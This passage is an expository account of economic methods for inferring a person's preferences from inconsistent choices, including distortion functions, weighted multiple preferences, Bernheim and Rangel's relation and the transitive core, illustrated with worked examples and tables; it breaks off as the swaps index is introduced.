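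If a person reports one option at least two places above another, they must therefore really prefer it. The first report has L two places above R, and the second has C two places above L, so the latent ordering is C, L, R. Swapping the first two parties produces the first report, and swapping the last two produces the second.

The voter never reported this ordering. If the conjecture about small errors is true, an analyst who assumed that one of the voter's two reports was correct would have inferred the wrong ordering.

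Testing this conjecture means checking that the inferences contain no cycles of two or three options. A voter who reported L, C, R and then R, C, L would fail the test, because the first report implies that L is better than R and the second implies that R is better than L.

The answer is unique only if the data settle the order of every pair of options. A report settles a pair if it places another option between them. Two reports settle a pair if a third option is above both in one report and below both in the other. C and R are next to each other in both of the voter's reports, but L is above them in the first and below them in the second. L is therefore better than R, and C is better than L, so C is better than R. With only the first report, three orderings would have been possible: L, C, R; C, L, R; and L, R, C.

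The conjecture assumes the options are about equally far apart in utility. If the voter were nearly indifferent among all three parties, even tiny errors could put the parties in any order. An analyst therefore needs some idea of how strong the voter's preferences are before using her reports to infer them.

### Overruling a unanimous ranking

A distortion function can even lead the analyst to reject a comparison that all the data support. Suppose a person ranks four options twice, first as c, b, a, d and then as d, b, a, c. She puts b above a both times, but c and d swap first and last place, so small assessment errors cannot explain the two rankings.

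Rubinstein and Salant consider the conjecture that a person who makes a large mistake also makes smaller ones. If she reverses two options in her latent ordering, she also reverses everything between them. For example, if her latent ordering is x, y, z but she reports z above x, then under this conjecture she must report z, y, x.

Under this conjecture, b cannot be better than a. Suppose it were.

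1. If d were better than both, the first report would have reversed d and a. It would then have had to put a above b, but it put b above a.
2. If d were worse than both, the second report would have reversed b and d. It too would have had to put a above b.
3. So d must lie between b and a. The same argument, with the two reports exchanged, shows that c must also lie between them.
4. That leaves b, d, c, a and b, c, d, a. If the ordering were b, d, c, a, the first report would have reversed d and a, and so should have put a above c, but it did not. If it were b, c, d, a, the second report would have reversed c and a, and so should have put a above d, but it did not.

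Only two latent orderings fit the data: c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c. Under either one, the person reversed the entire ordering once, as if she had read the answer scale upside down, and swapped only a and b the other time. She therefore ranked a and b in the wrong order both times.

The two candidates disagree about every pair except a and b, so the analyst can firmly conclude only that a is better than b. The person reported the opposite on both occasions, so a rule that uses only unanimous rankings would have put b above a.

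The argument is valid, but its conclusion is no more certain than the conjecture. The two reports give no evidence that the person was confused about a and b. A simpler explanation is that she really prefers b to a and has unstable opinions about c and d. The example shows how much a distortion function can add to the data, which is a reason to want independent evidence for that function.

### Using information about the frame

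So far the analyst has used only the set of displayed orderings, without recording the circumstances, or frame, that produced each one. The distortion functions have described only what a person might display in at least one frame. If the analyst knows how each frame affects the displayed ordering, recording the frame allows further inferences.

Suppose a website shows some products in a special colour, and a shopper gives those products a bonus of unknown size, which may be zero. If a product without the colour ranks above another, it must be better, because the colour cannot have helped it. If a coloured product ranks above a plain one, the analyst doesn't learn which is better. Suppose the shopper ranks a above b and b above c, both when only b has the colour and when only c has it. The first case shows that a is better than b and c, and the second shows that b is better than c.

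Ignoring the frame can make preferences impossible to distinguish from attention. A person might look at a limited number of options in a fixed order and choose the best of them. If the analyst knows how many options she looked at, her choices when she looks at only one reveal the order in which she notices them, and her choices when she looks at all of them reveal her preferences. Otherwise, the analyst can identify only the pairs in which one option is both better and easier to notice, because the person never chooses the other option over it. Salant and Rubinstein point out that the two orders play the same role in this ranking, so the analyst cannot tell which one is the person's preference.

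### Advertising and the strength of preferences

The methods above recover at most a ranking. In Rubinstein and Salant's last scenario, how choices change with the frame also gives some information about how much better one option is than another.

A shopper has a positive utility u(x) for each product x and has seen i(x) advertisements for it. She chooses the available product with the highest i(x)u(x). Suppose she ranks a above b when she has seen twice as many advertisements for b as for a, but ranks b above a when she has seen four times as many.

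| Advertisements for a | Advertisements for b | Displayed ranking | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | a above b | u(a) > 2u(b) |
| 1 | 4 | b above a | u(a) < 4u(b) |

The utility of a is therefore between two and four times that of b. The upper limit comes from the reversal, and if she had always ranked a above b, the analyst would have found only a lower limit. The analyst could narrow the range by observing her choice after she has seen five advertisements for b and two for a, which would show whether the ratio is above or below 2.5.

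With more products, each comparison gives one inequality, and the conjecture is consistent with the shopper's rankings if some set of utilities satisfies every inequality. Suppose she also ranks b above a third product, c, after seeing equal numbers of advertisements for each. Then u(a) must be more than twice u(c). If she also ranked c above a after seeing three advertisements for c and two for a, u(a) would have to be less than 1.5 times u(c). No utilities could satisfy both inequalities, so the analyst would have to reject the conjecture.

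With enough advertising, the shopper will choose any product from any menu, so all products appear equally good to an observer who ignores the advertisements.

The estimate that the ratio lies between 2 and 4 also depends on assuming that advertisements multiply utility in proportion to their number. If their effect grew with the square root of the number, the same choices would put the ratio between 1.4 and 2. As with utilities inferred from gambles, the numbers describe the person's tastes only if the model of how she chooses is correct.

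### Applying the method to real choices

It is not always clear which circumstances count as frames. The economist Bernheim imagines asking a man to order lunch for a meeting a week away. The man may order a salad if we ask him just after he has eaten, and a sandwich if we ask later, when he is hungry. If he cares only about what he eats at the meeting, the time of the question is a frame. But if he also cares about what he orders and when, the two occasions offer him different options, and his choices may be consistent. The same doubt applies to the man in Rubinstein and Salant's example, who might like c more on Mondays.

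If the person made all four choices in the example data in the same frame, the method cannot use them, because the choices do not form an ordering. Distortion functions cannot help, because they only relate one ordering to another.

An analyst could get around this by assuming that the frame changed between questions. Suppose the person is a satisficer with perfect recall who saw each menu in alphabetical order, and her standards varied. She took the first option listed in three of her four choices: a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and a from {a, b, c}. Those options may only have been good enough, so these choices reveal nothing about her ranking. But she took c from {a, c} even though a came first, so a was not good enough and c must be better. Under this conjecture, only the choice of c over a reveals a preference, and it is the one choice that would be a mistake if her ranking were a, b,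 c.

However, if her standards can change before every question, no choices could refute the conjecture. We could infer only that a later option is better than an earlier one she passed over, and such inferences can never form a cycle. The latent ordering c, b, a would fit anything she did. Rubinstein and Salant avoid this problem by requiring a complete ordering from each frame, so that one standard has to explain several choices.

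This requirement is hard to meet with real data. In the experiments on repeated choice, people often chose differently from the same pair under the same conditions. The method does not account for such variation, because it uses only the set of orderings a person displays and ignores how often she displays each. A voter who reports L, C, R 99 times and C, R, L once gets the same latent ordering, C, L, R, as one who reports each equally often. A single recording error could also make a correct conjecture appear false.

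Rubinstein and Salant suggest replacing the distortion function with one that gives the probability of each displayed ordering. An analyst could then ask which latent ordering is most likely and which conjecture fits best. If large errors were possible but rare, the voter with 99 identical reports would probably have the latent ordering L, C, R. In *Satisficing with a variable threshold*, Kovach and Ülkü (2020) develop a probabilistic model of this kind, in which a person draws a standard at random before each choice and chooses nothing if no option meets it. Even in this model, her choice probabilities do not always reveal everything about her preferences and standards.

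Passing the test is weak evidence for a conjecture. A person who displays only one ordering passes the tests for both satisficing with perfect recall and small errors, whatever that ordering is. Rival conjectures that fit the same data may also imply different latent orderings. Bernheim objects that such methods force economists to take firm positions on how people decide, for which they often have little basis. Benkert and Netzer suggest looking for that basis outside the choices. For example, eye-tracking or browsing records could show whether a shopper looked at the second page of results.

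## How do Green and Hojman explain choice as a compromise among several preferences?

Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, assume that a person holds several conflicting preference orderings at once and that each choice is a compromise among them. A diner might want the tastiest dish, the healthiest and the cheapest. She can rank the dishes consistently by each of these aims, but her choices may still be inconsistent because no single aim determines them all. Rubinstein and Salant, by contrast, look for one true ordering that circumstances distort.

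### From weights to choices

The model has two parts, a set of weights and an aggregation rule. Every strict ordering of the options has a weight of zero or more, which measures how strongly the person holds it, and the weights add up to 1. The aggregation rule turns these weights into a choice from each menu, like an election in which each ordering is a ballot counted in proportion to its weight.

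Scoring rules are the standard example. Each ordering gives every option a score based on its position among the available options. The top option gets 1, the bottom one gets 0, and a lower position never scores more than a higher one. The rule multiplies each score by the weight of its ordering, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Plurality voting gives 1 for first place and 0 for any other. The Borda count uses equally spaced scores, which are 1, ½ and 0 on a menu of three. On a menu of two, every scoring rule is majority rule.

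Suppose a person gives a weight of 0.4 to the ordering a, b, c; 0.3 to b, c, a; and 0.3 to c, a, b. If she chooses by plurality vote among these orderings, she makes all four choices in the example data.

| Menu | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0.7 | 0.3 | – | a |
| {b, c} | – | 0.7 | 0.3 | b |
| {a, c} | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | c |
| {a, b, c} | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | a |

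The pairwise choices form a cycle for the same reason as the tenant's choices among flats. The model also explains why she takes a from the full menu but c from {a, c}. The weight on the ordering b, c, a counts towards b when b is available and towards c when b is missing, so c overtakes a in the smaller menu.

Many other weights also produce the example data. If the person holds only these three orderings, plurality voting gives those data whenever (a, b, c) has the largest weight but less than one half. Most of the weight could also fall on an ordering and its exact reverse, with 0.48 on (a, b, c), 0.42 on (c, b, a), and 0.05 on each of (b, c, a) and (c, a, b).

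Whether a set of weighted preferences explains a choice can depend on the voting rule. With weights of 0.4 on the ranking a > b > c, 0.35 on b > c > a and 0.25 on c > a > b, plurality voting still picks a from the full menu. The Borda count picks b, by 0.55 to 0.525, because the rankings that put b second have more weight than those that put a second.

### Bounds on welfare

The choices do not determine the weights, so Green and Hojman characterise every set of preferences that could have generated the choices, and use all of these sets to compute bounds on welfare changes. Baldiga and Green (2010) say in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences* that the method treats the weighted preferences as relevant to the person's welfare, but not the rule that combines them.

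In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) illustrates Green and Hojman's method with a person who always chooses x over y when offered only those two options. Any explanation of her choices must give more than half the total weight to preferences that rank x above y, and may give them all of it. So all her preferences may rank x above y, but they cannot all rank y above x. The method allows no stronger conclusion, even though her behaviour is consistent.

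For the example data, we can find bounds on the total weight of the orderings that agree with each pairwise choice. With plurality voting, they are:

| Comparison | Weight must be more than | Weight must be less than |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1/2 | 1 |
| b over c | 1/2 | 1 |
| c over a | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The choice of a from the full menu sets the last limit. To win by plurality, a must come first in orderings with more than a third of the weight, and all of those orderings rank a above c.

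No weight can reach 1, whatever scoring rule the person uses. To see why, suppose that all her orderings rank a above b.

1. Any of them that ranks b above c must also rank a above c, by transitivity.
2. The orderings that rank b above c have more than half the weight, because she chooses b from {b, c}.
3. So the orderings that rank a above c also have more than half the weight, and she should choose a from {a, c}. But she chooses c.

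The same argument works for the other two pairs. Her orderings cannot all disagree with a pairwise choice either, since orderings with more than half the weight must support it. So when choices cycle among three options, the orderings do not all agree on any pair, and a welfare test that requires unanimity cannot rank any pair in the example data.

A person whose choices all fit the ranking a, b, c might hold only that ordering, in which case her preferences are unanimous. But she might also give a weight of 0.4 to the reverse ordering, c, b, a, without this ever changing her choice. Bernheim calls such an ordering a minority preference. Green and Hojman think ordinary welfare economics goes beyond the evidence when it assumes that consistent choosers have no minority preferences.

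Bernheim objects that a preference's influence on choice may not match its importance to well-being. For example, a smoker's craving may usually decide whether she lights a cigarette, even if her concern for health matters more to her welfare. The preference orderings also leave out how much better one option is than another. An option could be slightly better according to preferences with 60% of the weight but disastrous according to those with the other 40%.

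Bernheim also objects to restricting which scoring rules are allowed. Green and Hojman claim only that people choose "as if" they were combining several preferences, not that they actually do so in their heads. If a rule outside the permitted class explains the same choices with different preferences, it is an equally good "as if" description, so it is hard to justify ignoring those preferences. Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel avoid this problem by defining welfare directly in terms of choice.

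### The least conflicted explanation

Baldiga and Green suggest selecting, from the explanations that fit a person's choices, the one with the least internal conflict. They measure conflict as the probability that two orderings, drawn at random according to the weights, disagree about the best option on a randomly drawn menu. They justify the criterion partly by its simplicity and point out that economists already use it implicitly. When a person's choices fit one ranking, economists attribute only that ranking to the person, although more conflicted explanations would also fit.

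Baldiga and Green compare two explanations of the example data. The first splits the weight equally between the rankings a > b > c and c > b > a, and the second splits it equally among a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Both produce ties, so an explanation counts as successful here if the observed choice is among the tied winners. The first explanation also requires second place to be worth at most half as much as first place, since otherwise b would win from the full menu.

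Green and Hojman find that the three-way split has less conflict if the person only faces pairs, and the same amount if all four menus are equally likely. They conclude that which explanation has less conflict depends on the menus she faces. But an equal split between the rankings a, b, c and c, a, b also fits all four choices, and has less conflict in both cases.

| Orderings, with equal weights | Conflict if only pairs occur | Conflict if all four menus are equally likely |
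|---|---|---|
| a, b, c and c, b, a | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b | 4/9 | 1/2 |
| a, b, c and c, a, b | 1/3 | 3/8 |

Both orderings in the last row rank a above b, so the preferences agree on that pair. The earlier proof doesn't rule out this explanation because it applies only when majorities are clear. Here, {b, c} and {a, c} are both ties, and the person happens to break them in the directions that complete the cycle. Like the explanation based on differences too small to notice, this one is much less plausible if she makes the same choices every time.

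### Why the general model excludes nothing

Green and Hojman (2015) extend the model beyond scoring rules in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*. Their main requirement is monotonicity. If the person chooses y, and some weight then moves to orderings that rank y higher but keep the other options in the same order, she must still be willing to choose y.

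For example, suppose a person puts 2/3 of the weight on the ranking x, y, z and 1/3 on z, y, x, and chooses y. If half the weight on z, y, x moves to y, z, x, the only change is that y rises from second place to first in some of her preferences. A rule that now made her reject y would violate monotonicity.

Green and Hojman also require neutrality, meaning that the names of the options do not matter, and a form of continuity, which prevents a tiny change in the weights from making a clear winner lose. They represent the rules that satisfy these conditions with a generalised score. For each option x on a menu A, let Q₁ be the weight of the orderings that put x first, Q₂ the weight of those that put it first or second, and so on. The person chooses the option with the highest value of

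g(x) = H(Q₁, Q₂, …)

Here H is an increasing function that may differ for each menu. A scoring rule is the special case in which H is linear.

With the original weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the values for the full menu are:

| Option | Weight on first place | Weight on first or second place |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Neither b nor c does better than a in either column, so a gets the highest score, or ties for it, under any increasing H. These weights therefore explain the example data under many rules.

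The representation does not cover every rule that meets the three conditions. For example, a person could choose the option whose worst result in pairwise comparisons is best. This rule is monotonic, neutral and continuous, but it can treat two sets of weights differently even when the positions in the table are the same.

Green and Hojman's main result is that almost every monotonic rule of the kind they consider can generate any choice function, given suitable weights. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here, similar to saying that a number drawn at random from an interval will almost certainly not be exactly one half. The mathematician Donald Saari had already proved this for scoring rules.

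1. Give equal weight to all six orderings. By neutrality, every menu is then a tie.
2. To produce a particular choice function, we have to break each tie in favour of the right option. This means controlling five differences in score: one for each of the three pairs and two for the full menu.
3. Six weights that add up to 1 leave five that we can vary freely. Under a typical rule, small changes in the weights can adjust the five differences independently, so we can make any option win from any menu.

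With four options, there are 17 differences to control and 23 free weights.

The model can explain why someone would choose an option that loses every pairwise comparison. In an example from Baldiga and Green, the weights are 0.49 on the ranking a, b, c, 0.48 on c, b, a, and 0.03 on b, c, a. Both b and c beat a by 0.51 to 0.49. But plurality voting picks a from the full menu because a gets 0.49 of the first places, while c gets 0.48 and b gets 0.03.

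Green and Hojman acknowledge that choice data alone cannot refute the model. They suggest that this may be a strength, because experimenters have reported every kind of inconsistency that is possible with three options. But because the model can fit any behaviour, fitting a particular person's choices is no evidence for it. The model also can't predict what that person will choose from a new menu, since some set of weights would fit any choice. To test the model or predict with it, an analyst has to restrict the orderings or the rule.

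### What restrictions buy

The model can be restricted to two preference orderings, which fits the many theories in behavioural economics that describe a conflict between two motives, such as emotion and reason or self-interest and generosity. Suppose a person gives weight 0.55 to the ordering a, b, c (from best to worst) and 0.45 to b, c, a, and chooses by Borda count. They choose a when only a and b are available, but b when c is available too.

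| Menu | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0.55 | 0.45 | – | a |
| {a, c} | 0.55 | – | 0.45 | a |
| {b, c} | – | 1 | 0 | b |
| {a, b, c} | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.225 | b |

She chooses a over either alternative in a pair, but she chooses b from the full menu because neither ordering ranks b below second. Her pairwise choices can form a cycle only through the way she breaks ties. When one ordering has more than half the weight, it decides every pair, so her pairwise choices follow that ordering. When the weights are equal, every pair on which the orderings disagree is a tie.

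Two orderings also cannot explain the choice of an option that loses both its pairs. The heavier ordering would have to put that option last, so it would get less than half of the first places, while the heavier ordering's top option would get more than half. No monotonic rule would then choose the losing option.

The Borda count rules out this last pattern however many orderings the person holds. With three options, an option's Borda score is its average share of support in the two pairs that contain it. An option that loses both pairs scores less than ½, but the three scores average ½, so another option must score higher. The Borda count is therefore one of the exceptions to the general theorem.

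Ties aside, the 24 choice functions on three options divide as follows.

| Choices | Number | Typical monotonic rule | Borda count | Two orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs and full menu fit one ranking | 6 | possible | possible | possible |
| Pairs fit a ranking, but the second option wins from the full menu | 6 | possible | possible | possible |
| Pairs fit a ranking, but the third option wins from the full menu | 6 | possible | impossible | impossible |
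| Pairs form a cycle | 6 | possible | possible | impossible |

The column for two orderings allows any monotonic rule. With plurality voting, the heavier ordering would decide every choice, so the choices would be consistent.

Green and Hojman apply the restriction to someone dividing a dollar with another person, who can keep all of it, 75 cents, or 50 cents. When only two of these options are available, the person keeps the larger amount, but when all three are available, they keep 75 cents. Self-interest ranks the options from the largest share to the smallest, and generosity ranks them in reverse. If self-interest has a weight of 0.55, it decides every choice between two options. With all three options, a scoring rule selects 75 cents if second place earns more than 0.55 times the score of first place. The Borda count doesn't select 75 cents because it gives second place only half the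 score of first.

An analyst can also use knowledge of the options to restrict the orderings. If everyone prefers better mileage and greater safety, the analyst can exclude any ordering that ranks a car above one that is better in both respects and otherwise the same. Green and Hojman say that a typical monotonic rule then cannot explain choosing the worse car when the better one is available.

One can also require consistency across menus. In the general model, a person may count only first places on a menu of three but count every place except last equally on a menu of four. Suppose instead that an option's score depends only on its pairwise results, and always in the same way. Then if one option on a menu wins all its pairs and another loses all of them, the person never chooses the loser from that menu.

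### How many preferences?

Green and Hojman's orderings record only which option is better, whereas Ambrus and Rozen also let the aggregation depend on the size of utility differences. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) finds that even if the researcher knows the aggregation rule exactly, the model is typically not testable unless the number of preferences, or "selves", is also limited. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2012), measures how irrational a set of choices is and uses this measure to identify choices that a given number of selves can certainly explain, though they may be able to explain others too. Testing such a model therefore requires reliable evidence about the number of selves from a source other than the choices.

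de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, fix the number at two and also specify the rule. Each self scores an option by counting how many of the other available options it ranks lower. The person takes the option whose lower score is highest.

Suppose a tenant cares about how close a flat is to work and how good the local schools are. Flat A has better schools and flat B is closer to work. If only these two are available, each scores 1 on one criterion and 0 on the other, so the tenant would accept either. Then flat C becomes available, which is worse than B in both respects but closer to work than A.

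| Flat | Score for closeness | Score for schools | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The tenant now chooses B. This is the attraction effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. If C were instead the closest flat but had the worst schools, B would rank second on both distance and schools, and the tenant would choose it as a compromise. The same rule therefore explains both effects. Under Green and Hojman's scoring rules, the choice would also depend on how much weight each self has and how many points second place earns.

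However, the model fits far fewer choices. If a person would accept only x from {x, y}, both selves must prefer x, since any disagreement would produce a tie. A cycle of such choices would require each self to have cyclic preferences, so the model cannot fit it. The model therefore cannot fit the example data if each entry is the only option the person would have accepted. If some entries were one of two acceptable options, selves with the orderings a, b, c and c, a, b would fit all four choices.

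In return, de Clippel and Eliaz can identify the preferences almost completely. They cannot tell from the choices which self is which, but they can determine how both selves rank the options that matter on each menu. These are the options in the smallest group whose members together make everything outside it inferior for both selves.

### Measuring the degree of compromise

A model that fits every pattern of choices can still help measure how inconsistent a person's choices are. *A measure of choice irrationality based on opposite judgements* (Petralia, 2026) describes a person who compromises between one preference and its exact opposite. A compromise of degree i moves the person's top i options to the bottom and reverses their order.

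| Degree | Ordering when the true preference is a, b, c |
|---|---|
| 0 | a, b, c |
| 1 | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, b, a |

For example, a dieter may prefer yogurt to sorbet and sorbet to ice cream, and choose accordingly from every pair. If she takes the sorbet when all three are available, she has used the compromise of degree 1, which puts yogurt last. In this model, a person follows a single ordering on each menu and can switch orderings between menus, whereas Green and Hojman's rules combine all the orderings for every choice.

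Because the degree can change from menu to menu, the model can explain any choices starting from any preference. Petralia therefore measures irrationality by the highest degree needed for any menu, using the true preference that makes this number as small as possible. Consistent choices have a degree of 0.

The example data have a degree of 1, which two possible true preferences achieve. If the true preference is a, b, c, the compromise b, c, a explains the choice of c from {a, c}, and the true preference explains the rest. If the true preference is c, a, b, it explains the choices from {a, b} and {a, c}, and the compromise a, b, c explains the other two. These two candidates also formed the least conflicted explanation, and again the only ranking they share is a above b.

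Petralia proves that choices of degree 1 have at most two such candidates. But the share of choice functions with the highest possible degree approaches 100% as the number of options grows. At that degree, every ordering of the options is an equally good candidate for the person's true preference.

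## What can be inferred without a theory of the mistakes?

Rubinstein and Salant's method requires a conjecture about how circumstances distort choices, and Green and Hojman's requires a rule for combining preferences. Other economists have tried to infer preferences without either. Some keep only the comparisons that a person's other choices do not contradict, and others look for the ordering that best fits all of the person's choices.

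### Rankings that no choice contradicts

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. It does not matter whether she chooses x or a third option instead. One of the paper's illustrations uses the same four choices as the example data.

| Pair | Menus that contain both | Choices from those menus | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
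| a and b | {a, b}, {a, b, c} | a, a | a above b |
| b and c | {b, c}, {a, b, c} | b, a | b above c |
| a and c | {a, c}, {a, b, c} | c, a | none |

The relation is not transitive, because it ranks a above b and b above c but leaves a and c unranked. It still identifies a as the best option on the full menu, since only a has nothing ranked above it. On the menu {a, c}, neither option is ranked above the other, so both count as best, although she chose c.

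Bernheim and Rangel defend this tolerance with an example about jam. Suppose a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever only one other flavour is on offer, but buys nothing when there are 30 flavours. Her choices alone cannot settle what is best for her in the second case. It may be buying nothing, because she chose that, or strawberry, because she chose it over every alternative when the decision was easier.

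The relation can fail to be transitive, but it cannot cycle if the observer knows what the person chooses from every finite menu. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x. She has to choose something from {x, y, z}, but she can't choose y when x is available, z when y is available, or x when z is available. So the three rankings cannot all hold, and the same argument rules out longer cycles.

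The proof depends on observing a choice from the menu that contains every option in the cycle. If we observed only choices from the three pairs in the example data, the relation would rank a above b, b above c, and c above a. Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to predict missing choices, but this requires a reliable model of behaviour.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that a criterion that never overrules a choice can rank only the pairs that their relation ranks. A criterion overrules a choice if it ranks x above y when the person once chose y with x available, because it then implies that she could have done better on that occasion. Since their relation never overrules a choice, it never reverses a unanimous ranking, whereas one of Rubinstein and Salant's conjectures did.

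If the person displays a complete ordering in each frame, the relation keeps the comparisons on which all the orderings agree. This lets us see how much Rubinstein and Salant's conjectures added to the data in their two main examples.

| Displayed orderings | Bernheim and Rangel's relation | Rubinstein and Salant's latent ordering |
|---|---|---|
| c, a, b on Monday; a, c, b on Friday | a and c above b | c, a, b |
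| L, C, R; then C, R, L | C above R | C, L, R |

In the first row, the theory of satisficing settles one further pair. In the second, the theory of small errors settles two.

### More data, fewer rankings

A new observation can remove a ranking from Bernheim and Rangel's relation, but it can never add one for a pair the person has already faced. The three pairwise choices in the example data produce three rankings, and the choice from the full menu removes one of them. If she took b from {a, b} on another day, the ranking of a above b would also be removed, whether she did so once in 1,000 choices or 500 times. More data on the same pairs can therefore make the relation coarser, whereas in most statistical work more data make an estimate sharper. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if an analyst considered every conceivable circumstance, inconsistencies might make choices almost useless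 as a guide to welfare.

The problem is less serious when the inconsistencies are small. Suppose a person will pay up to £10 for a bottle of wine after seeing a low number, and up to £12 after seeing a high one. The relation ranks buying above not buying at £9, and not buying above buying at £13. The ranking is unclear only between £10 and £12. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their relation approaches the standard one as all of a person's choices approach those that maximise a single utility function. This result depends on the size of errors, not their frequency, so it does not cover someone who almost always chooses well but very occasionally takes a terrible option.

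Bernheim and Rangel would ignore choices made when the person misunderstood the options. For example, someone might choose x when an experimenter describes the options aloud, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should trust the choice of x. American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, though they know that traffic comes from the right. We would not infer that they are indifferent to being hit. Bernheim and Rangel would use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to identify such cases. They call a choice a mistake if it was made in suspect conditions and contradicts choices made in better ones.

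Asking the person which of her choices should count does not solve the problem, because her answer is another choice, and adding it to the data can only remove rankings. Her answer helps only if the analyst gives it more authority than the choices it overrules, and the analyst cannot justify that from her choices alone.

With the example data, the result is again either the ranking a, b, c or a cycle, depending on which choice the analyst ignores. Ignoring choices therefore brings back part of a theory of mistakes, because the analyst has to say where the mistakes occurred, though not what ranking the person would display after making them.

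### Checking each comparison against other options

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, proposes a method that can discard a comparison even if no choice directly reverses it. It starts from a record of how the person compares every pair, which may contain cycles. The transitive core ranks x at least as high as y exactly when both of these conditions hold for every option z:

- If z ≿ x, then z ≿ y.
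- If y ≿ z, then x ≿ z.

So x must do at least as well as y against every option. The result is always transitive, but it can leave pairs unranked.

Nishimura derives this rule from six axioms for methods that turn a complete record into a transitive ranking:

1. Prudence: the method ranks x at least as high as y only if the record does.
2. Principle of revealed preferences: if the record has x ≿ y, and this comparison is not part of any cycle, the method keeps it. A cycle may include ties here, provided that at least one of its comparisons is strict.
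3. Neutrality: renaming the options changes only the names in the result.
4. Inverse: reversing every comparison in the record reverses the result.
5. Downward consistency: if the method ranks x at least as high as y based on the comparisons within some set of options, it also does so based on any smaller set that contains both.
6. Upward consistency: if the method ranks x at least as high as y based on each set of three options {x, y, z}, it also does so based on the whole record.

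If there are more than three options in total, the transitive core is the only method that satisfies all six.

It returns nothing from the pairwise choices in the example data. The person chose a over b, but b beats c and a loses to c, so a does not do at least as well as b against every option. The other two comparisons fail in the same way. Any method that satisfies prudence and neutrality must give this result. The pairwise choices form a cycle in which the three options have equivalent positions, so by neutrality a method that ranked a above b would also have to rank b above c and c above a. By transitivity it would then rank b at least as high as a, which would violate prudence.

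We can include the choice from the full menu by treating a and c as tied, since the person chose each of them once when the other was available. All four choices then fit the rule that she takes an option that nothing else on the menu strictly beats. The core then ranks a above c and leaves the other two pairs unranked. It does not rank a over b because c ties with a but loses to b, and it does not rank b over c because a ties with c but beats b. It ranks a above c because no option conflicts with ranking a at least as high as c, but b conflicts with ranking c at least as high as a, since b beats c and loses to a.

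Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks the two pairs that the core leaves open, but not the pair that the core ranks. So even methods that avoid a theory of mistakes can differ on which comparisons are trustworthy.

### Where the transitive core succeeds

The core works much better when inconsistency comes from differences too small to notice, as in a semiorder. For example, a drinker choosing among the 1,000 cups of coffee, with 0 to 999 grains of sugar, might prefer less sugar but notice only differences of more than 100 grains. She would be indifferent between the cups with 0 and 1 grains. But she would prefer the cup with 0 grains to the one with 101, and be indifferent between the cups with 1 and 101. Because the cup with 0 grains does better against the cup with 101, the core ranks it above the cup with 1. Similar comparisons rank every other pair, which recovers the full order from 0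 to 999.

Nishimura proves more generally that, for a continuous range of options, the core recovers the exact utility order behind a semiorder if some two options differ in utility by more than twice the smallest noticeable difference. In the coffee example, 150 cups would be too narrow a range. The drinker could not distinguish any of the cups with 49 to 100 grains from any other cup, so those cups would all tie.

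A single odd comparison in an otherwise consistent record also does limited damage. Suppose a person prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, except that she prefers 0 to 101. Every one of her 5,151 comparisons is part of some cycle, so a method that discarded all such comparisons would leave nothing. The core discards only the 201 that involve 0 or 101, and ranks the numbers from 1 to 100 correctly. If her one exception were instead to prefer 0 to 2, the core would discard only the three comparisons among 0, 1 and 2.

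The core's results are less convincing in some other cases. Suppose that when a person compares two payments, she halves the value of the later one if it comes a year or more after the other. She is then indifferent between £100 now and £200 in one year, and between £200 in one year and £400 in two years. But she prefers £400 in two years to £100 now, because she halves the £400 only once. The core ranks £400 first, £200 second and £100 last. It ranks £200 above £100, despite her indifference between them, because of how she compares each with other options. For example, she prefers £200 in one year to £300 in three years, but prefers £300 in three years to £100 now.

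This ranking may be right if she is patient about long delays. If she just doesn't think about the difference between one year and two, it is probably wrong, because the core treats her neglect of the second year as a preference.

The method also needs a complete record of choices. If an observer knows that a person chose a over b and b over c, but has not seen her choose between a and c, the method returns nothing, even though the choices are consistent. Nishimura shows that no method satisfies all six axioms when records can be incomplete.

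### Choices between lotteries

Comparisons between lotteries can survive the transitive core and still violate expected utility theory. In *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018) also require the ranking to satisfy independence. They take the transitive core, then keep p over q only if the comparison survives mixing both lotteries with any third lottery in any proportion. They call the result the rational core and interpret it as the comparisons the person is sure about.

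Applying the independence step before the transitive core never leaves fewer comparisons than the reverse order, and can leave more.

Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok use the rational core to examine preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose someone chooses gamble p over gamble q, but finds p exactly as good as $8 and q exactly as good as $9. If her preference for p were in the rational core, p would have to do at least as well as q against every option. She finds q as good as $9, so she would have to rank p at least as high as $9 too. But she finds p only as good as $8, so she should prefer $9 to p. Her choice of p over q therefore can't be one of the comparisons she is sure about.

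### The ordering that needs the fewest swaps

An analyst who needs a complete ordering can choose the one that fits the data best. The economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proposed a way to do this in 2015. For each choice, the analyst counts the available options that a candidate ordering ranks above the chosen one, which is the number of swaps needed to move the chosen option to the top. The analyst then averages these counts, weighting each by how often the choice occurs. The best-fitting ordering is the one with the lowest average, and that average is called the swaps index.

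If the four choices in the example data are equally frequent, the costs are:

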